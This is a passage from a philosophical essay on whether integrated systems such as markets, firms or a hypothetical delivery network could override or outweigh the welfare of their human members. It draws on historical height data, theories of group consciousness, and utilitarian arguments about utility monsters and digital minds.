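Political trends have also become less encouraging since Heylighen wrote. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, reported in 2025 that global freedom had declined for 19 years in a row. Over much the same period, the number of internet users roughly quadrupled. This makes it hard to treat freedom as a dependable result of integration, though it doesn't prove that integration reduces freedom.

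Ashby's law does support the more modest conclusion that if people have knowledge a central planner lacks, and no machine can use it as well, a system should do better by letting them act on it. *Differentiation of individual selves facilitates group-level benefits of ultrasociality* (2016) makes the related claim that human groups get the best results when their members remain distinct individuals. This is a good argument against Soviet planning, and it means people have some protection as long as their judgement is hard to replace.

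### Farming and the loss of autonomy

That claim about distinct individuals was a response to a much gloomier theory. In *The economic origins of ultrasociality*, Gowdy and Krall (2015) argue that farming turned humans into something more like ants. They call a species ultrasocial if it has a complex division of labour and city-states and depends almost entirely on agriculture. By their account, humans share this way of life with a few social insects, such as leafcutter ants, which grow fungus for food.

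Farming let groups manage what went into producing their food, divide labour more finely, and become more productive as they grew. The groups that made the most of these advantages outcompeted the others, and populations expanded. Gowdy and Krall claim that individuals lost autonomy in the process. In *Ultrasocial* (2021), Gowdy argues further that people now sacrifice their well-being to the global market. He sees a mismatch, which began with farming, between what the system requires and what is good for most people in it.

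The article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with 26 commentaries, several of which reject its explanation. Krasnow (2016), in *Ultrasociality without group selection*, argues that hunter-gatherers already had the psychology needed for complex societies, including abilities to trade, form alliances and spot people who don't do their share. He also points out that natural selection acts on reproduction, not quality of life. People eat too many Big Macs because their inherited desires no longer suit their surroundings, and they may crowd into unhealthy cities for the same reason. Competition between groups isn't needed to explain either behavior.

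Sheskin, Lambert and Baumard (2016) agree that individual advantage can explain large societies. They think a large society works like a better market for partners because people have more choice about whom to cooperate with. According to another commentary, early farming was hardly collective, since households worked small plots and stored their own crops, even in a settlement as large as Çatalhöyük in Turkey. *Human agricultural economy is, and likely always was, largely based on kinship* (2016) similarly holds that the main productive unit was the family, so if people gave up autonomy, they gave it up to relatives.

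The anthropologist Hal Levine also doubts that we can learn much about human history from ants. He argues that farming alone doesn't produce states, because people in parts of New Guinea and the Amazon have long grown crops with little inequality. He puts more weight on war and on elites who wanted control over more people. If he is right, many of the people whom early states exploited lost out to kings rather than to a system with goals of its own.

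These commentaries weaken the claim that the group prevailed over its members, but most are compatible with the claim that farming made people worse off. Suppose a family started to farm because it could then feed six children instead of four. Nobody overrode that family's interests, but after a few generations there would be too many people to live by hunting, and the family's descendants would have to keep farming even if it meant a poorer diet and more disease. Farming would then have increased reproduction while reducing welfare, even though no goal of a larger system was involved.

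### What the bones of early farmers show

Skeletons provide some evidence about health, because children who are often hungry or ill tend to become shorter adults. But genes also affect height, and Europe's early farmers descended mostly from Anatolian migrants, so they might have been short for genetic reasons.

Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues tried to separate the two influences in a 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They studied 167 people who lived in Europe between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago and whose remains yielded both DNA and measurable long bones. They estimated each person's height from the bones and compared it with the height predicted from that person's DNA.

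Relative to that prediction, early farmers were on average 3.82 cm shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them (p = 0.040). When the team also adjusted for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.120). This adjustment matters because genetic predictions of height work less well in populations that differ from the modern Europeans used to develop them. The study makes it fairly likely, but not certain, that the first farmers had a harder childhood than hunter-gatherers did.

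Height also recovered. Compared with the early farmers, and again allowing for genes, people were 1.95 cm taller in the Copper Age, 2.70 cm taller in the Bronze Age and 3.27 cm taller in the Iron Age. This pattern fits the idea that the change to farming was hard on people and that later generations partly adapted, perhaps with better crops and more milk. It doesn't fit a simple rule that people do worse as the whole grows, because societies were becoming larger and more unequal over these millennia.

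### Shorter Americans in a richer country

Income per person in the United States more than doubled during the nineteenth century, but the average height of native-born men fell from 173.5 cm for those born in 1830 to 169.1 cm for those born in 1890, according to height estimates that the economic historian Richard Steckel compiled. Life expectancy also seems to have fallen during the first half of the century.

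Most of the evidence comes from soldiers, so the size of the decline in height is uncertain. Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz argued that healthy, well-paid men may have become less willing to enlist as civilian wages rose, in which case soldiers could have become shorter while the population didn't. Ariell Zimran tested this by linking soldiers to census records to estimate how recruits differed from other men. After he corrected for the difference, a decline of 0.64 inches (1.6 cm) remained between men born in 1832 and those born in 1860. The decline was therefore probably real, though perhaps smaller than in the raw figures.

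Historians also disagree about the cause. John Komlos emphasises food. As towns grew, meat and milk became more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and farmers sold food that their own children would once have eaten. Others emphasise disease, which canals, railways and migrants carried into places that had been fairly isolated. This is an example of a drawback Heylighen acknowledges, that germs spread more easily when people and goods move more easily.

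On either account, economic growth harmed many of the people who produced it, at least while they were children. This shows that a system can become much richer and better connected for decades while its members' health gets worse. It wasn't a case of override in practice, though, because the American economy wasn't directed towards any outcome that required shorter citizens.

### The gains since the late nineteenth century

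The trend then reversed. American men born in the 1960s averaged about 177 cm. Timothy Hatton found that the average height of European men rose by around 11 cm between the mid-nineteenth century and 1980. The average height of South Korean women rose even faster, and those born in 1996 were about 20 cm taller than those born a century earlier.

Global life expectancy at birth rose from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73 in 2023. Much of the increase came from a fall in deaths among young children. Political rights also spread. In 1893, New Zealand became the first country to allow all women to vote in national elections, and now almost every country that holds elections does. In the richest countries, the typical working week fell from more than 60 hours to about 40.

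These gains are far larger than the earlier losses, and they happened while people became much more dependent on distant firms, states and machines. They are the best evidence for Heylighen's view, but they don't show that integration caused the improvement or that the improvement will continue. If people gained because the system depended on their work, the gains may be at risk when it depends on them less.

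### Which gains depended on people being needed

Scarce labour is the explanation that depends most directly on people being needed. When the Black Death killed at least a third of England's people in 1348–50, the survivors' work became more valuable, and over the following century labourers' real wages roughly doubled. In the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries, employers also had to pay more to attract workers as industry expanded, and better-paid families could buy more food.

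But scarcity doesn't always help the people who are scarce. The economist Evsey Domar pointed out in 1970 that landowners with plenty of land and few workers have a strong reason to stop those workers from leaving. In Russia, peasants lost the right to leave their lord's land in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when labour was in short supply. Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky (2011) explained how scarcity can either hurt or help workers. It makes each worker's output more valuable, which increases what an employer can gain from coercion. It also improves the offers workers can get elsewhere, so workers who can take up those offers gain and are harder to coerce.

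American slavery is the clearest evidence that being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment. Slaveholders needed enslaved people's work so much that they fought a war to keep it. Steckel studied height records from ships that carried enslaved people along the coast and found that young enslaved children were shorter than almost all modern children of the same age. Those who survived began to catch up from about the age of ten, and as adults they were only a few centimetres shorter than free white men. Steckel attributes this to slaveholders giving little meat to children who were too young to work and feeding them better once they went into the fields. Slaveholders treated human beings almost purely as instruments, even though demand for their labour was high.

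Some of the gains could have come from mass politics instead. In an influential theory, Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. People without jobs can threaten a revolution, although strikers who can shut down a railway are more threatening. States also needed many soldiers, and several countries widened the vote at the end of the First World War. So winning the vote probably depended partly on being needed as workers or soldiers.

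People's votes can help others whose work nobody needs yet. Grant Miller (2008) compared American states that gave women the vote at different times. After women gained the vote, local spending on public health rose sharply and child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent. The children couldn't vote and few had jobs, but politicians now needed women's votes.

Public health reforms also had support from people who didn't need the poor. Cholera spreads through shared water, so a rich family could gain from clean water in a slum even if nobody there worked for them. It isn't clear how much water treatment reduced deaths. David Cutler and Grant Miller (2005) credited clean water with nearly half of the fall in mortality in large American cities in the early twentieth century, but Mark Anderson, Kerwin Kofi Charles and Daniel Rees later re-examined the evidence and found a much smaller effect.

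Technology is the explanation that depends least on people being needed. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston compared income with life expectancy across countries and estimated that 75 to 90 percent of the worldwide rise in life expectancy from the 1930s to the 1960s came from factors other than higher national income, such as vaccines and the use of insecticides against malaria. A vaccine works equally well for someone with no economic value to anybody. Somebody still has to pay for it, but this is much easier when it costs a few cents than a month's wages.

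People can do well without being needed, at least if they have votes and live in a rich country. Most retired people no longer work, but remaining life expectancy for Americans aged 65 rose from about 12 years in 1900 to about 19.5 in 2023. Pensions, publicly funded medical care and better treatment for heart disease all contributed. However, retired people have earned pensions that younger workers hope to receive as well, and many have children who would object if the state abandoned them. Their experience is therefore weaker evidence about a society in which hardly anyone works.

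American adults without a college degree have fared worse. Employers' demand for many of them has weakened since the 1970s, though they still have the vote. Anne Case and Angus Deaton found that in 1992, 25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree could expect to live 2.6 years longer than those without one. By 2019, the gap was 6.3 years. Case and Deaton attribute much of this to the disappearance of good jobs, while others, such as the economist Christopher Ruhm, give more weight to the supply of opioids. If Case and Deaton are even partly right, having the vote has not fully made up for the weaker demand for these people's work.

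The evidence suggests that people gained for several reasons. Being needed helped people most when they could also leave, strike or vote. New medicines helped almost everyone they reached. Rights that people won partly because they were useful have since protected many who are not useful to any employer, but no country has tested whether such rights survive when employers have no use for most of its adults.

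### Organic alignment

Some people hope to design systems in which what is good for the whole is also good for its members. Core Memory reported the 2025 launch of Softmax, a ten-person San Francisco start-up founded by Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. Shear, who earlier ran the streaming service Twitch, believes the same general principles govern how ants in a colony, people in a team and cells in a body come to work together.

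Softmax calls its approach organic alignment. According to its *scaling alignment*, this occurs when individuals who depend on each other take on a shared goal, "the healthy development and flourishing of the group as a whole". The company wants organic alignment to include both people and AI systems. It contrasts mainly with hierarchical control, in which someone at the top gives an AI system rules or goals and makes it comply. Shear has compared failures of hierarchical control to coups and failures of organic alignment to cancer. He accepts that under organic alignment each member has to keep aligning itself and can go wrong at any step.

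Softmax's favourite model, the many-celled body, is worrying for people who would be in the position of cells, since a body's healthy development requires some healthy cells to die. People also have far more interests of their own than cells do. Softmax could reply that a group of people can't flourish unless its members do. That may be true of a family or a friendship, but it is much less obvious for a delivery network, which might flourish as a business while its drivers are exhausted. To rule this out, the definition would need to include the flourishing of each member.

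Softmax describes its mission as turning the study of alignment into an empirical science, so its approach is still research rather than an established method. Its open-source project Metta trains simple AI agents to gather resources on a simulated grid, and explores whether they cooperate more when they share rewards as relatives share genes. Such experiments could show when cooperation among these agents is stable. But the experimenters decide what counts as a reward for the agents, and nobody can redesign a human driver in the same way to benefit when a retailer does.

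### Hierarchical agency

Kulveit, who has also written about gradual disempowerment, argued in his 2024 essay *Hierarchical Agency* that we lack a good mathematical theory of agents made of other agents, and proposed developing one. Game theory describes how agents on the same level deal with each other, such as two firms that compete or two drivers who want the same shift. It is much less useful for describing how a firm relates to its employees when both the firm and the employees have beliefs and goals.

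Economists have a theory of how an owner can get a manager to serve the owner's interests. But the owner and the manager are separate people, whereas a firm with goals of its own consists partly of the people it directs. Employees' goals affect the firm's goals, and the firm's rules and training then change what the employees want. Kulveit would like a theory that covers influence in both directions. Such a theory might make precise the difference between a group that exploits its members and one that helps them achieve their own aims, and it might apply equally to a firm, a state and a network of AI agents.

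The essay calls for such a theory but doesn't supply one. Su Hyeong Lee, Risi Kondor and Richard Ngo took a small step in this direction in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). They represent each agent by the probabilities it assigns to a set of outcomes, and treat an outcome as better for an agent the more probable the agent considers it. The group's probabilities are a kind of weighted average of its members'. They proved that every member can strictly gain from joining such a group when there are at least three possible outcomes, but not when there are only two.

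Two possible outcomes aren't enough for every member to gain. Suppose the network must deliver in either 24 or 48 hours. One member gives 24 hours a probability of 90 percent, another gives it 60 percent, and the group settles on perhaps 75 percent. The second member gains because its preferred outcome has become more likely, but the first member loses. A third option that suits both fairly well, such as parcel lockers, can give the group something to agree on.

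The theorem shows that harmony between a whole and all its parts is mathematically possible, under a rather artificial definition of what is good for a part. It gives no reason to expect that competition between firms would produce such an arrangement, or that a group with one would keep it once a cheaper member became available.

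## Whether a collective could have a welfare of its own

Softmax hopes that groups of people and AI systems can flourish as wholes. It isn't obvious, though, that anything can be good or bad for a group apart from what is good or bad for its members. Spencer thought that nothing could. The last of the four differences he listed in 1860 between an animal and a society is that an animal has feelings as a whole and a society doesn't. He built a moral argument on this difference:

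1. The good of a whole counts for its own sake only if the whole can feel.
2. A society has no "corporate consciousness", meaning no feelings besides those of its members.
3. The members do have feelings, and they can't lose them.
4. So nobody may sacrifice citizens to the supposed good of the state, which exists only for their benefit.

Amputating a gangrenous foot doesn't wrong the foot, because its cells feel nothing and the patient is better off without it. But only the members of a society can feel, so Spencer concluded that the society should serve them. His argument still allows some people to bear burdens for others, as when a driver takes insulin to a patient in difficult conditions at night.

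Spencer asserted without argument that a society has no consciousness of its own. In the same passage he claimed that labourers feel less than educated people do, so he was a poor judge of who feels and how much. Later philosophers have given reasons to doubt each of his three premises.

### Block's nation of China

Many philosophers of mind accept functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays. Pain, for example, is the state that injuries usually cause and that makes a creature wince and want the pain to stop. If functionalism is right, it doesn't matter what a mind is made of, and a large enough group of people organised in the right way could feel pain.

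In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block describes a case meant to count against functionalism. Suppose there were a complete set of rules for your mind, stating what your body does and which state you enter next, given your present state and the signals from your senses. Block imagines the billion people of China carrying out these rules, connected by two-way radio to each other and to an artificial body. Satellites display a letter that shows the current state. Each citizen is responsible for one combination of letter and signal from the body, and when it occurs, presses a button that moves the body and changes the letter. For an hour, the system reacts to everything as you would. Functionalism implies that it also feels what you would feel, which Block finds absurd.

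One reply is that the system would be too slow to have a mind. Block answers that we can imagine intelligent creatures whose conversations we could follow only in time-lapse films. A better reply is that a brain doesn't seem likely to have feelings either. Block agrees, but points out that we know from our own case that brains can have feelings, and we don't know this about nations. If the artificial body screams, the best explanation is that somebody designed the system to imitate human screams.

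Block's argument is a good reason not to treat behaviour as proof of feeling, but the sense of absurdity it relies on is weaker evidence. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found that people readily say a group intends something but are reluctant to say it feels something. A later study by Bryce Huebner and colleagues suggested that this reluctance depends partly on culture.

Even if Block's system had feelings, they would have very little to do with how well China was doing. The system would feel pain when the artificial body stubbed its toe, but China's exports could collapse without making it any less content. So the example doesn't support the idea that a nation feels its own successes and failures.

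### Schwitzgebel's United States

Materialism is the view that people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised, with no need for an immaterial soul. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2015) argues that materialists who accept some fairly ordinary claims about animals and aliens should also accept that the United States, as it works today, probably has experiences of its own, in addition to those of individual Americans.

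Eric Schwitzgebel's imagined aliens include the "antheads", which look like woolly mammoths but have ten million tiny insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons. They learn our language, join our companies and enjoy Shakespeare, though no single insect has any idea who Shakespeare was. If they lived among us, most people would assume they were conscious. If those people were right, a whole could be conscious even if its parts were animals with gaps between them. Rabbits are conscious too, so a being doesn't have to be very clever to be conscious, and even a rather stupid group could be conscious if it had the right organisation.

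Schwitzgebel then argues that the United States has that organisation. It responds to threats and opportunities, its army goes round mountains instead of walking into them, and it keeps track of itself through the census. He also compares the amount of information exchanged within the country and within a brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and an eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells, which makes 3 × 10¹⁶ cells, counting one eye per person. Much of what people see is the work of other people, and if 1/300 of this stimulation counts as communication between them, the total is again 10¹⁴.

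The fraction is a guess, and light from a wall built 50 years ago barely counts as communication. But Schwitzgebel accepts that quantity alone proves little, since a huge download wouldn't be conscious. His argument is weaker where it moves from rabbits and antheads to a country. We think rabbits are conscious largely because their brains resemble ours, and we would think antheads conscious because they talk and behave as we do. The United States has no brain, and it never reports a feeling that isn't some person's. Schwitzgebel can answer that rabbits and antheads must have something in common that makes them both conscious. The United States also has the usual candidates, such as complex, goal-directed information processing. That is a serious challenge, but it depends on those candidates being correct. He acknowledges that his argument may instead show that materialists need better criteria,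 or that nobody should be very confident in a general theory of mind.

The philosopher David Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing the idea, that most of the cleverness of the United States comes from individual Americans and only a little from the connections between them. An extreme case would be an alien controlled by two little people chatting inside its head, and few would say that the alien had a third mind. Schwitzgebel replies that 300 million people exchange vastly more information than two do, and that specialised subsystems also do much of the work in human brains. His reply applies less well to the delivery network, which has only a thousand workers and whose firms exchange little besides prices, addresses and times.

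A larger group isn't necessarily a better candidate for consciousness. Schwitzgebel contrasts the United States, which acts as a unit in many ways, with a group made up of the United States, Germany and South Africa, and perhaps with humanity as a whole. The global superorganism may therefore be a weaker candidate than some of the countries in it.

Even if the United States had experiences, it would be hard to say what was good for it. Schwitzgebel thinks people who believe it is conscious can sensibly refuse to guess what it feels like to enforce an embargo. The country would also have nothing to gain or lose from its experiences unless some of them were pleasant or unpleasant.

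### How integrated a group is

*What is it like to be a group agent?* (List 2018) argues tentatively that group agents have little or no experience. List accepts that they can be aware of things in the sense of holding information they can use and report, as the FBI can be aware of a fact in an investigation. He also describes his university as asleep during the holidays, when only an emergency such as a scandal will wake it. But this kind of awareness does not settle whether being the FBI feels like anything.

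To answer that question, he turns to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. According to this theory, a system is conscious to the degree that it integrates information, which is measured as Φ (phi). In a simple version of the theory, one divides the system into two parts, gives one part random states, and calculates how uncertain this makes the other part's next state. One then repeats this in the other direction and adds the two results. Φ is the total for the division across which the parts depend on each other least, adjusting for their size.

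Suppose a system has four switches, A, B, C and D, which all update once a second. A and B copy each other's previous state. C copies D's previous state. D copies C's previous state if A was off, and takes the opposite state if A was on.

- **A and B alone.** If B's state is random, A's next state is equally likely to be on or off, which is one bit of uncertainty. The same is true in the other direction, so Φ is 2 bits.
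- **C and D alone.** For any fixed state of A, the calculation is the same, and Φ is again 2 bits.
- **All four.** The weakest division runs between the two pairs. Random states in A and B make D's next state uncertain by one bit, while random states in C and D have no effect on A or B. Φ is therefore 1 bit, less than for either pair.

List thinks organisations are much like the four switches. A company's sales department and its factory are each more closely connected internally than they are to each other. Even the board isn't very tightly integrated, because if half the directors began to vote at random, the other half could carry on fairly sensibly. People also do most of an organisation's information processing in their own heads. He concludes that a group's Φ would be well below a mouse's.

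Two observations about brains support the theory. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but seems to contribute nothing to consciousness, and its structure suggests that it is much less integrated. When researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, activity spreads in a complicated pattern if the person is awake, but stays local or becomes uniform if the person has lost consciousness.

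But the theory is highly controversial. More than 100 researchers called it pseudoscience in a 2023 open letter, and the results of a large test published in *Nature* in 2025 challenged both it and a leading rival, global workspace theory. According to global workspace theory, consciousness arises when information from many specialised processes enters a shared store that they can all draw on. List grants that a group could have such a store but doubts that it would be enough for experience. Nobody can calculate Φ for a whole brain or a company, so his comparison with a mouse is an informed guess.

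*What it might be like to be a group agent* objects that List dismisses group consciousness too quickly, since groups could in principle reach the necessary integration. List allows that a science-fiction group might reach it, so the two sides may not differ much about existing firms. Adding software wouldn't obviously change the result for the delivery network. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch have argued that ordinary digital computers integrate very little information at the level of their circuits, whatever programs they run.

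### The exclusion rule

Tononi's theory also includes the exclusion postulate, under which, when a part and a whole both integrate information, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious. In the example, A and B would have a tiny experience, C and D would have another, and the four switches together would have none. A human brain presumably has a far higher Φ than any firm, so the postulate gives List a second reason to deny that firms feel anything.

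But if the Φ of a group ever rose above that of its members, the members would stop being conscious. Schwitzgebel imagines an election with enough ballot questions, organised in the right way, for the electorate to integrate more information than any voter's brain does. A single extra postal vote could raise the electorate's Φ above the voters' own. Every voter would then lose consciousness at the same moment, while continuing to talk and fill in ballots exactly as before.

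This contradicts Spencer's belief that people can't lose their feelings by belonging to a society. It would also mean that a society and its members could never have feelings at the same time, so their feelings could never conflict. If the society had feelings, the drivers might still complain about the ice, but none of them would feel miserable. But if the rule is correct, a driver who knows that she is conscious can infer that she is not part of a larger conscious whole.

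The philosopher Hilary Putnam had earlier proposed a simpler ban, that nothing able to feel pain has parts that can separately feel pain, because he wanted to rule out swarms of bees as single subjects. Block points out that a strict version would exclude pregnant women. He also has a counterexample to a more careful version, which would apply only to parts that are crucial to how the whole works. He imagines people much smaller than electrons, who fly spaceships in a way that perfectly imitates ordinary matter. You move to their part of the universe, eat food made of these ships, and after a few years consist mostly of them. Your brain works just as it did before, and it seems unlikely that you would have stopped feeling pain.

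Tononi defends his rule partly by appealing to the principle that we shouldn't assume more things exist than we need to. Schwitzgebel replies that this principle is hard to apply to parts and wholes, since nobody treats the existence of protons and electrons as a reason to deny that hydrogen atoms exist. He adds that Tononi accepts that a simple light sensor has a tiny amount of consciousness, and so has little basis for rejecting group consciousness because it seems strange.

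A better argument for having some rule is that every head would otherwise contain billions of almost identical minds, because a brain without one of its neurons integrates nearly as much information as the complete brain. But this supports only a rule for choosing among near-duplicates. Such a rule could allow both a person and a country to be conscious, since they are not near-duplicates.

Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, offers materialists another way to deny group consciousness. Roughly, under his principle, a group is not conscious if it works as it does because its members think about their relation to the whole. Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, objects that the principle seems ad hoc and may not rule out consciousness in the groups that actually exist. The delivery network illustrates his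 objection, because most of its drivers are thinking about the next address, not the network.

None of these rules has enough support to settle whether people could be part of a conscious whole and remain conscious themselves. The lack of evidence that present-day firms and networks feel anything is a better reason than any of these rules to doubt that they do.

### Whether welfare requires feeling

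Spencer's first premise, that only a whole that can feel counts for its own sake, fails if something can have a welfare without any feelings. A common example for this idea is a man whose friends secretly despise him. He never finds out, so his life feels as pleasant as it would if they loved him. Many people think his life still goes worse, because he wants real friends and doesn't have them. Some philosophers conclude that welfare is getting what one wants.

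If satisfying desires is enough for welfare, group agents would be strong candidates for having it, because they have states that work as desires. For List and Pettit's imaginary company, buying the safety guard that none of its three owners wanted would then be good for the company itself.

The view that welfare consists in getting what one wants may attribute welfare to far too many things, since even a thermostat might count as wanting a warm room. It also implies that a board of directors could improve its company's welfare in an afternoon by adopting a hundred goals that the company had already met. People can't usually acquire desires so easily.

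One could reply that a desire counts only if it involves caring about something. But caring seems to involve feeling, which would restore Spencer's premise. The deceived man's case shows that things a person never notices can be bad for him. But he can feel, and he cares about his friends, so his case doesn't show that anything can be bad for a being that has never felt anything.

List similarly suggests that an agent must be capable of experience before it can matter morally for its own sake. Companies would still have duties, and people could hold an oil company responsible for a spill, but a company would have only those rights that serve individuals. He applies this to *Citizens United*, the 2010 case in which the US Supreme Court extended some free-speech rights in election campaigns to corporations. On his view, defenders of those rights would have to show that they benefit individual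 people, and couldn't appeal to the corporations' own interests.

### Plants and thermostats

Some environmental philosophers hold that a plant has a good that counts morally, even though it has no feelings or desires. If that is right, a human-built system may not need a mind to have such a good. Basl and Sandler, in *The good of non-sentient entities*, trace a plant's good to natural selection. Roots take up water today because doing so helped the plant's ancestors survive. So roots are for taking up water, and a drought is bad for the plant because it prevents this.

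The problem case for Basl and Sandler is an organism that people design and build, such as a bacterium with a synthetic set of genes. If a wild bacterium has a good of its own, it is hard to deny one to a synthetic bacterium that works in the same way. But the synthetic bacterium is also an artefact, and if it has a good of its own, there seems to be no principled way to exclude ordinary artefacts. A thermostat's sensor, like a plant's root, is there because of what it does. Basl and Sandler accept that ordinary artefacts have a good of their own, though they see this as a drawback of their view.

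One can also argue in the opposite direction that, because nobody owes anything to a thermostat, having a good of this kind isn't enough to give plants or anything else moral claims. Basl later used this result against biocentrism, the view that every living thing counts morally for its own sake. According to a review of his book *The Death of the Ethic of Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he presents biocentrists with a dilemma. If they reject the account based on selection, they lose the only available explanation of how something without feelings can have a welfare. If they accept it, they must give moral status to many things that nobody wants to include.

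A defender might look for an account of living things that excludes artefacts. Holm (2017), in *Teleology and biocentrism*, considers one based on present organisation instead of a history of selection. On this type of account, a plant has a good of its own because its parts maintain the whole and the whole maintains its parts. This would exclude a thermostat but strengthen the claim of the delivery network, which spends its income from parcels on the repairs and wages that let it deliver more. Hurricanes and candle flames also maintain themselves for a while, so they might qualify too.

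The strongest intuition for biocentrism comes from a case the philosopher Richard Routley described in 1973. The last person on earth, who is about to die, destroys every living thing he can reach. Many people feel this is wrong, even if he destroys only plants. But they may think trees are valuable without thinking that trees have a welfare. Burning the last copy of a great symphony would also seem wrong, though nobody thinks it would be bad for the symphony.

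### What it means for a group to do well

People often say that a team, a family or a country is doing well. In *What Is Group Well-Being?* (2022), the philosopher Eric Wiland pointed out that philosophers had written little about what this means. The simplest answer is that a group's welfare is some combination of its members' welfare, such as the total or the average. But these can give different results. If a club has ten members with a welfare of 8 each on some scale, and ten people with a welfare of 6 each join, the total rises from 80 to 140 while the average falls from 8 to 7.

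Neither figure matches how people usually talk about a group doing well. A football team can win the league with a squad of miserable players, and a band can break up to the benefit of all four musicians. "Doing well" here seems to mean that the group is achieving its goals or holding together. That this success matters for the group's own sake is a further claim. If a band broke up and this made no difference to the lives of the musicians, their fans or anybody else, the only thing left to regret would probably be the music it would have made, which again is a matter of value and not of the band's welfare.

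Groups can still matter a great deal, since nobody can have friendship, a shared language or the experience of singing in a choir alone. But these things are good for the people who share them, and a description of those people's lives would already include them. If the welfare of the delivery network is simply the welfare of its thousand workers, adding it to theirs counts the same welfare twice.

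The accounts give quite different answers about the network:

| Account of welfare | Does the network have a welfare? | What would be good for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and unpleasant feelings | Very probably not | Unknown, and not necessarily fast delivery |
| Satisfied desires, with or without feeling | Doubtful, because its parts have no consistent set of aims | Delivery within 24 hours, if that is what it wants |
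| Satisfied desires, but only in a being that can feel | Very probably not | Unknown |
| Functional good | Yes, if this counts as welfare | Accurate maps and sound tyres |
| The combined welfare of its members | Yes, but nothing beyond theirs | Safe roads, decent pay and free evenings |

If welfare consists of satisfied desires and doesn't require feeling, a single planning system for all the firms would strengthen the network's claim to a welfare by making its aims more consistent, even if what the network feels stayed the same. The drivers might reasonably ask why a software contract should create a new being whose wishes people have to respect.

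## Whether its interests could outweigh those of people

Suppose a software contract did create such a being. All the firms in the delivery network adopt one planning system, and the network acquires a welfare of its own. Each of the 1,000 people who work there falls from 10 units of welfare to 4, a combined loss of 6,000 units, while the network gains some amount W.

Anyone who ranks outcomes by total welfare should approve of this if W is greater than 6,000. It makes no difference to the total that the losers are human, or that the whole gain goes to a single subject.

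In practice, nobody could be sure that the network had any welfare. If the chance that it did is 1 percent, the expected gain is 0.01 × W, so W has to exceed 600,000. That is 60 times the 10,000 units that the workers had between them before the change.

This gives the workers less protection than it seems to. If someone claims that W is ten million, even a 0.1 percent chance is enough, because the expected gain is then 10,000. It is also unclear how anyone could check such a claim. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that in the standard theory of preferences, multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number changes none of its choices. The network's behaviour might therefore show that it minds a six-hour delay twice as much as a three-hour one, but not whether it minds either as much as a driver minds missing her daughter's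 birthday.

### Counting members twice

In the sums above, the network's welfare is entirely separate from that of its workers. If it instead consists of their welfare plus something extra, X, then W equals X − 6,000 and already includes the workers' loss. The change is then an improvement if X is greater than 6,000, or equivalently if W is greater than zero. Requiring W to exceed 6,000 would mean requiring X to exceed 12,000, which counts the workers' loss twice.

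Here the mistake favours the workers, but it can easily harm outsiders. Suppose the merger raised each worker's welfare by 6 units, or 6,000 in total, while noise and traffic lowered the welfare of people along the new routes by a total of 8,000. The merger would cause a net loss of 2,000. But a planner who counted 6,000 for the workers and another 6,000 for "the network" would wrongly calculate a gain of 4,000.

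Interests are harder to weigh if a whole and its parts could share a single experience. If two friends' brains were connected so that both felt whatever happened to one hand, a hammer blow to that hand would seem about twice as bad as one person's pain, which suggests counting the pain once for each friend. But much of what is bad about pain is the fear and distress it causes in the rest of a person's mind, and the friends don't share that. One could therefore count the shared sensation once and the distress twice. By the same reasoning, if the network felt a driver's misery, the only additional harm would be the misery's effect on the rest of the network's experience.

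### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagined "utility monsters", beings that gain enormously more from people's sacrifices than those people lose. If the network gains two units for each unit its workers lose, their fall from 10 to 4 gives it 12,000. Pushing them from 4 to 0 would give it another 8,000, and anyone who judges outcomes by the total should approve of that too. Nozick thought such sacrifices were plainly unacceptable, and he offered utility monsters as an objection to utilitarianism.

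Some utilitarians would accept the conclusion. They can argue that our reaction to the monster is unreliable because we can't imagine what it stands to gain. Derek Parfit thought it was hard even to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best-off human's. If we can't picture such a life, we are likely to underestimate how bad it would be to deny it to someone.

In a 2021 book chapter, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom say they think AI could make something like the utility monster real. They prefer the term "super-beneficiary", a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A digital mind might run thousands of times faster than a brain and fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. It might also have much stronger pleasures, because engineers wouldn't have to copy the imbalance between pain and pleasure that may exist in animals.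 Evolution may have made pain more intense because an animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no single meal could gain it nearly as much.

Shulman and Bostrom also consider the size of minds. If welfare rises faster than resource use as minds get larger, a few giant minds would produce the most welfare for the same resources. If it rises more slowly, vast numbers of tiny minds would be better. They suggest it would be something of a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. This part of their argument would give the most support to the claim that a superorganism's interests could outweigh those of people, but it concerns large minds, and a large organisation need not have one.

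Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't entirely avoid the problem. Suppose a supply of energy could sustain one human for a month or ten digital minds for a year. Many people who would never let anyone kill a human to benefit a being that would gain more than the human lost still think scarce help should go where it does the most good. By that standard, the digital minds have a strong claim to the energy.

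*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper conflates one being outweighing humans by itself with a great many beings doing so together. Easy copying, the first of the paper's routes to super-beneficiaries, shows only how digital minds could become numerous. The case for a single delivery network outweighing humans would have to rest on its speed, intensity or size, or on desires that are unusually easy to satisfy.

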